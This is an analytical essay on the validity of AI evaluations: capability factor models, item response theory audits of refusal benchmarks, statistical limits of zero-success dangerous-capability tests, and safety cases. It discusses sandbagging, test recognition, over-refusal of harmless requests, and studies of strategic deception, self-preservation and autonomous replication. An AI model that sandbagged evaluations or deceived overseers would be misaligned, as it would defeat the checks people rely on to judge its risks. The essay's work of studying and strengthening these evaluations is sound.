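The matrix $L$ records how much each subtask depends on each capability, and $\mathbf{e}_j$ is error, such as the effect of an oddly worded prompt. Computer scientists have instead used observational scaling laws, which compress the scores into a few weighted averages and predict new tasks from those. This method has no error term, so the effect of the odd wording counts as capability. Kearns's own "structured capabilities" model keeps the error term and adds that capabilities depend on the model's size, $n_j$, measured by its number of parameters:

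$$\mathbf{f}_j=\mathbf{w}\log n_j+\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_j.$$

The vector $\mathbf{w}$ gives the effect of size on each capability, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_j$ allows two models of the same size to differ.

Size is like age in a study of children. If a researcher tested 5- to 15-year-olds together, reading, arithmetic and shoe size would all correlate, and a factor analysis would find one dominant factor that was mostly age. Kearns found a dominant factor in the latent factor model that appeared to reflect size, and it disappeared once the model took size into account. The structured model also fit the data better on measures that penalize complexity and predicted scores on held-out subtasks more accurately than the scaling laws did.

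None of these methods started from a definition of reasoning, so useful prediction doesn't require one, at least for similar tasks. The held-out subtasks came from the same benchmark as the rest. A harder test would compare how well theory-defined capabilities and statistically derived ones predict success on less similar tasks, such as freelance projects. If the theory-defined capabilities predicted better, Freiesleben would have a practical argument for starting with a theory, as well as a conceptual one.

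### Whether the human theory fits

Kearns describes a 2024 study in which Ilić and Gignac tried to fit the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory to the scores of 591 models from the same leaderboard. They assigned the leaderboard's tests in advance to human abilities such as fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, and reading and writing, but could not get an acceptable fit. The scores instead fit a structure with a general factor that affected every test and one mixed factor for reading, writing and specialized knowledge. The general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variance in scores, and model size explained about a quarter of the variation in that factor.

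Something like the top level of the human theory appeared, but the separate abilities at the middle level, including reasoning, did not. This is evidence, though not strong evidence, that the theory does not simply transfer from people to models. The tests came from a leaderboard whose creators had not designed them to separate those abilities, and the models date from early 2024. A better study would use tests designed for the theory, compare models of similar size but different training, and publish the expected correlations in advance.

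If the middle level again failed to appear, Freiesleben would face a difficult choice. He recommends starting from a human theory partly because it keeps "reasoning" close to its ordinary meaning, but he also accepts that the network for models may end up different. Revising the network changes the meaning of the word, and readers told that a model reasons well would then again draw the wrong conclusions.

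### Whether refusal is one attribute

A tendency to refuse harmful requests is a more promising candidate for a real attribute than reasoning, because developers deliberately train models to have it. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) adopted Borsboom's definition and asked whether one such attribute could underlie a safety score. Nearly every model passed three of the four relevant datasets on HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, so they used results from the fourth, HarmBench, which had 81 models and 398 usable items.

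Their method was item response theory, which estimates how strongly a model has a trait together with the difficulty of each item. In its basic form, the probability that model $i$ passes item $j$ is

$$P_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's tendency to refuse, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty, and $a_j$ is how sharply the item separates models. When $\theta_i=b_j$, the model refuses half the time, and if $a_j=1$, a model whose $\theta$ is one unit higher refuses 73 percent of the time. If all the responses depended on a single tendency, one $\theta$ per model should predict them about as well as several.

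Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the responses and predicted them from the rest. A model with separate dimensions for direct requests, requests within a longer context and requests for copyrighted text predicted them better than the best model with one dimension. Its log-loss (a measure of prediction error) was 0.258, compared with 0.322. It typically gave the actual outcome a probability of about 77 percent, up from 72 percent with one dimension.

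Much of the separation seems to come from the copyright items. Stewart and colleagues point out that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on whether it memorized that text. Memorization is therefore a source of construct-irrelevant variance in these items. When they removed the items, two dimensions still predicted better than one in all five data splits, but only by 0.278 to 0.293, or about one percentage point on the same scale.

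The audit refutes the claim that this HarmBench score measures a single attribute in these models. It does not settle whether harmful refusal exists, since a real tendency to refuse could drive responses to the direct requests while memory affects responses to the copyright ones. Stewart and colleagues also did not test causation, the other half of Borsboom's definition. Their reasoning is closer to Kane's than their starting point suggests, because they treat "one attribute drives the responses" as the warrant that connects the score to a claim about the model, then try to refute it.

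*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and fitted HarmBench with a single dimension. About ten well-chosen items were enough to recover HarmBench's full ranking of models, with a correlation above 0.9. The study used 296 HarmBench items, which is roughly what remains without the copyright requests. The audit found only a small gain from a second dimension on those remaining items, so the two studies may not conflict, and a single scale may be good enough for ranking.

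One dimension was clearly too few to describe the results across all eight benchmarks. In the 134 models with complete data, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47 percent of the variance in the models' estimated abilities and three explained 77 percent. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models that refused more harmful requests on HarmBench also tended to refuse more harmless ones on OR-Bench-Hard. An average safety score can therefore hide this trade-off, and a model that refuses indiscriminately may score higher than others.

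The researchers warn that their names for the factors are summaries and not necessarily validated constructs. The "truthfulness" factor combines a test of truthful answers with a set of harmful requests, which no obvious theory would put together. The three groups also match how the benchmarks were scored. Language models judged all four benchmarks in the refusal group, simple text matching scored both in the contextual-harm group, and a classifier and a text-similarity metric scored the truthfulness pair. The factors may therefore partly reflect the scoring methods, and rescoring all the responses with one judge would help test this. A researcher who had started with a theory of safety would probably have noticed the odd pairing sooner, which gives some support to Freiesleben's position.

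Settling whether refusal is real in Borsboom's sense takes an intervention, not just better correlations. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran something close to one while testing whether they could detect models that fake their results. They told models to be as cautious as possible on HarmBench's direct requests. When the instruction covered every item, the estimated tendency to refuse rose by a median of 1.69 units, enough to take a model from refusing half the time to refusing 84 percent of the time on an item with $a_j=1$. When it applied only to a model's weakest category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared, the overall estimate changed by about 0.3. Models can evidently become more cautious about some requests without becoming equally cautious about all of them. But an instruction is a crude intervention because it may override whatever normally governs refusal. A more direct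 test would be to train a model to refuse one kind of harmful request and measure how much its refusals of other kinds change.

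## What a safety evaluation would have to argue

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can do something seriously harmful or help someone else do it. A company deciding whether to release a model often needs evidence that it can't, which is harder to get than evidence that it can. A model that breaks into a test network can clearly do so, but one that fails isn't necessarily incapable, because the evaluators may have given it poor tools, run too few trials or chosen an unusual network. These evaluations therefore need an interpretation/use argument at least as much as an algebra test does.

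### From failed trials to a release

Suppose a company asks a new model to break into a simulation of a power company's network. The model fails all 100 trials, and the company concludes that it can release the model to the public. The table lays out the argument for that decision. The example is invented, and a real argument would be much longer.

| Inference | Conclusion | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
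| Scoring | The model scores 0 out of 100 at its best | Graders would notice a success, and evaluators get as much out of the model as attackers would |
| Generalization | It would succeed in less than 3 percent of similar trials | The trials are independent, and there are enough of them |
| Extrapolation | It would rarely help anyone break into a real network | Nobody could succeed in a real attack with a model that fails this test |
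| Decision | The company may release it | The remaining risk is acceptable given the possible harm, and the company has dealt with other dangers separately |

The chain has no theory-based inference because it includes no claim about hacking ability as an underlying trait. To claim that the model lacks this trait, the company would first have to show that hacking ability is a single ability, and the HarmBench audit shows how easily that assumption can fail.

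Scoring is harder here than in a college, where students usually want to pass. A company that hopes to release its model benefits when the model fails, and a model that recognizes the test might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Even without bad faith, elicitation (evaluators' effort to get a model's best performance) can fall far short. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a security benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5 percent of the software flaws of one type. After another team built better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work, the same model exploited 71 percent on its first attempt and all of them when it could retry.

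How thoroughly evaluators must elicit a model's capabilities depends on the threat. If the worry is misuse, they only have to elicit more than attackers could. They can gain an advantage by testing a version without safety training, or by training the model further on the dangerous task, though they lose that advantage if someone steals the model's weights. If the worry is that the model might act on its own, they need to find the limit of what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody has a principled way to tell when elicitation has reached that limit, so evaluations can establish only lower bounds on capability.

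### What zero successes can show

There is a statistical upper bound, but it is on something narrower. If the trials are independent and all $n$ fail, the standard exact bound at confidence level $1-\alpha$, given in *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026), is

$$U=1-\alpha^{1/n}.$$

If the model fails all 100 trials, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its success rate is $U=1-0.05^{1/100}=0.0295$, or about 3 percent. This bound applies only to similar tasks with the same tools and instructions, and a better team might achieve a higher success rate with the same model.

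Three percent is also a weak assurance. If the true success rate were 0.1 percent, the model would fail all 100 trials with probability $0.999^{100}$, or about 90 percent. Yet if people made a million attempts after release, about 1,000 would succeed. An attacker who tried 1,000 times would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, turn the problem into a formal test. The evaluator first names a threshold rate $p_0$ that would be unacceptable. The test then asks whether $k$ successes in $n$ trials are few enough to conclude that the true rate is below $p_0$. With no successes and 95 percent confidence, the condition is

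$$(1-p_0)^n\leq 0.05.$$

Ruling out a rate of 1 percent takes 299 clean trials, and ruling out 0.1 percent takes 2,995. An evaluator who tests several capabilities needs more, because each test is another chance to declare a dangerous model safe. With the simplest correction, Bonferroni's, an evaluator testing ten capabilities would need 528 clean trials for each at the 1 percent threshold. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer a sequential test, which checks the results as they arrive and needs up to 40 percent fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. They applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings were based on too few trials for the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims implied.

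All these figures assume independent trials. If the 100 trials were ten attempts on each of ten networks, and the model always did the same thing on a given network, the evaluators would have only ten independent results, and the upper bound would be 26 percent. Sandbagging is worse, because one decision by the model to hold back could determine every result.

A test that finds no harm can be strong evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows this by comparing two hypotheses about a model. Suppose that before a test of 520 prompts, a harm rate of 1 percent and a rate of 0.5 percent seem equally likely. If no prompt produces harm, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50 to about 7 percent. But if the two rates are 0.1 and 0.05 percent, it falls only to about 44 percent. For very rare harms, even 100,000 trials without harm would change the odds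 very little.

Kaur suggests making each trial more revealing, so that fewer trials are needed. For example, a team of testers might break a dangerous model 90 percent of the time and a safe one 10 percent of the time. If the team fails once, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. Getting the same reduction from ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 of them. These rates are invented, and a real team would have to estimate its own, perhaps by testing its methods on models already known to be dangerous. A high success rate isn't enough, because if a team breaks safe and dangerous models equally often, its failure to break a model is not evidence that the model is safe.

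### Why more trials cannot repair a poor proxy

The company can't test its model on a working power grid, so it has to use a proxy task. The problem is worse for biological weapons. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that evaluators can't observe whether an amateur could build one with AI's help, but they can measure whether a model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test about making a pathogen.

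In the illustration, suppose the model fails every trial because it never gets past the login page, which is the first step. A real attacker with a stolen password would skip that step, and the model might be very good at the later ones. Running 10,000 trials would reduce the upper bound on the proxy success rate to 0.03 percent. The success rate with a stolen password could still be 50 percent, since none of the trials measured it.

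Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute specify in another paper that success on the proxy must be necessary for success on the dangerous task. This condition favors proxies that are easier than the dangerous task. If a model fails when the evaluators give it a password and a map of the network, the company has a better reason to think it would fail without them. The evaluators could start some trials from each later stage of the attack to find out whether the login page was the only obstacle.

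Evaluators should also report how close the model came to completing the task. *Safety Cases* (2024) recommends a large margin of safety for arguments that a model is incapable, because people may improve its scaffolding after release. A model that gets no further than the login page and one that fails only at the last step would both score zero, but only the first provides such a margin.

### The release rule

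Even a well-supported success rate doesn't settle whether to release the model. If $N$ is the number of attempts people will make, $p$ the success rate and $H$ the average harm from a success, the expected harm is

$$N\times p\times H.$$

At a success rate of 0.1 percent, a million attempts would produce about 1,000 successes. If each costs $1,000 to clean up, the total is $1 million, which might be acceptable for a widely useful model. The same number of successes would not be acceptable if each caused a blackout in a city. To be 95 percent confident that the success rate is at most one in a million, the company would need about three million trials without a success. Rather than run that many, it would do better to look for other evidence, such as showing that its safeguards block attacks or that the model fails at much easier tasks.

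Delaying a safe model has drawbacks too, so the company has to decide which error is worse. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which covers studies of how much a model helps people do harm, argues that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. It therefore recommends studies large enough to detect the smallest worrying effect 95 percent of the time. If a study finds no significant difference between people with and without the model, the researchers should not call the model safe. They should run an equivalence test, which supports safety only if the data place the effect within a range the researchers declared harmless in advance.

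*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* warns against strict corrections for testing many hypotheses, while Bukkapatnam and Karuturi provide such corrections. The two recommendations are compatible because they apply to tests with different starting assumptions. Most studies of human assistance start by assuming that the model has no effect, so a strict correction makes danger harder to detect. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi start by assuming that the model is dangerous, so their correction makes it harder to claim that the model is safe.

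### Safety cases and other proposals

Several AI safety researchers have asked developers to be similarly explicit, without starting from Kane. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to outside experts. For existing models, they list three assumptions: the evaluators have considered every relevant threat, the proxy tasks are valid, and elicitation is adequate. They add seven for forecasts about future models, including that milder "precursor" abilities will appear early enough to give a warning.

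Two of the three assumptions for existing models fit directly into the illustration. Adequate elicitation belongs under scoring, and proxy validity belongs under extrapolation. The assumption about threats fits less easily because Kane's procedure begins with a score. A danger that nobody tested for has no score, so it enters the argument only as a condition on the decision. Barnett and Thiergart's list also has no separate entry for the number of trials, which the generalization step requires.

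Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* comes closer to a chain. It divides a capability evaluation into specifying a measure of risk, constructing a proxy task, eliciting the model's capabilities and extrapolating to deployment. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a template for arguing that a model is incapable. The template combines test results with an explanation of why the tests were good enough. AISI considers such an argument reasonable for weak models and less convincing as results approach a danger threshold.

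These proposals all contribute to what developers call a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. As in an interpretation/use argument, the assumptions are stated openly so that others can criticize them. But a safety case starts from the claim that a system is safe rather than from a test score, and developers may support that claim with tests, safeguards, monitoring and limits on access. An interpretation/use argument for one evaluation could therefore be one part of a safety case. If that argument fails, other evidence may still support the safety case, but the company can no longer cite the evaluation.

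Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains much of the material for an argument of Kane's kind about frontier models. Its section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend, rests on eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Another is that Anthropic's analysis of threats is sufficient, which is close to Barnett and Thiergart's first assumption. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognizing tests more often than it believes. The report is not a full argument of Kane's kind because it is organized around a level of risk and does not trace one score through to a decision to release a model.

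The European Union asks for some of this in its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The code's safety chapter requires signatories' evaluations to have internal validity, meaning that results are as accurate as possible within the test. It suggests showing this with large enough samples and measures of statistical power. Evaluations must also have external validity, which developers may show by documenting the test environment, its variety and how it differs from the real world. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that elicitation methods must match what potential misusers could do.

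Documenting the differences between a test and the real world is useful, but doesn't show that the test predicts anything. The code also sets no minimum sample size in its definition of internal validity. It most resembles Kane's approach at a later stage, when developers must justify to the EU's AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable and update their report if new developments seriously undermine that justification, including by casting doubt on the external validity of their tests.

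### How the existing evidence fares

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 combinations of study and property to rate. Three of the researchers rated each combination on construct, content and external validity, which are three of the forms that Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish. They rated each form as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and settled disagreements by majority vote.

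No study received a "reasonable" rating for external validity. Most experiments used artificial situations, often with prompts that pushed the model toward the behavior being studied. Six properties were rated "weakly plausible", as was loss of control overall. Autonomous replication was rated "speculative" because the two studies of it disagreed. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was rated "weakly implausible".

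"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. It also depends on the raters, since with stricter ratings five of the six weakly plausible properties would become speculative and only strategic deception would remain weakly plausible. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, and the studies cover models released up to mid-2025, so the verdict is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. They also note that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically without taking unacceptable risks. External validity may therefore stay low however dangerous the models become.

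Their method of combining ratings is less strict than Kane's. Two "reasonable" ratings out of three are enough for a strong verdict, and one study received that verdict as evidence against situational awareness even though its external validity called for caution. Under Kane's weakest-link rule, the study therefore supports a conclusion about the models in that test, but offers much less support for one about models in use.

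The evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

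This distinction matters for the next release because good evidence of alignment might carry over, at least partly, to a more capable model trained in the same way, but limited capability is no longer a reason for confidence once a model is more capable. So Anthropic and its reviewers could agree about the July models and still disagree about what it would take to release their successors.

### Paperwork and false assurance

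A written argument can make a weak case look rigorous. A company can fill in every step, describe each risk as "low" or "unlikely", and treat the finished document as proof that it did its job. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complains that AI companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify. Numbering the claims helps only a little if nobody can say what observation would count against a rating of "somewhat unlikely".

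Barnett and Thiergart share the worry about a false sense of security, but they think listing assumptions is part of the remedy, because critics can attack an assumption once it is in writing. METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Report provide some evidence for this, since METR would have had much less to dispute without a stated argument and threshold. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February edition and found that the argument about models automating AI research didn't adequately support its conclusion. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November and covering the August edition, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

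Critics also need access and independence. For the November review, Anthropic gave METR extensive private data. Jurkovic and colleagues had worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of their review, although it made no redactions and they changed none of their conclusions. Reviewers who see only the company's report can find gaps in the reasoning but can't easily check whether the evidence is as the company describes it.

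Criticism may also have no effect on the release. Barnett and Thiergart would let regulators halt development when a developer can't justify its assumptions, which would give criticism consequences. But they also believe that nobody can currently justify some assumptions about autonomous systems, such as full elicitation. Applied strictly, their rule would stop work on any model whose safety case depended on those assumptions, even if the model was safe.
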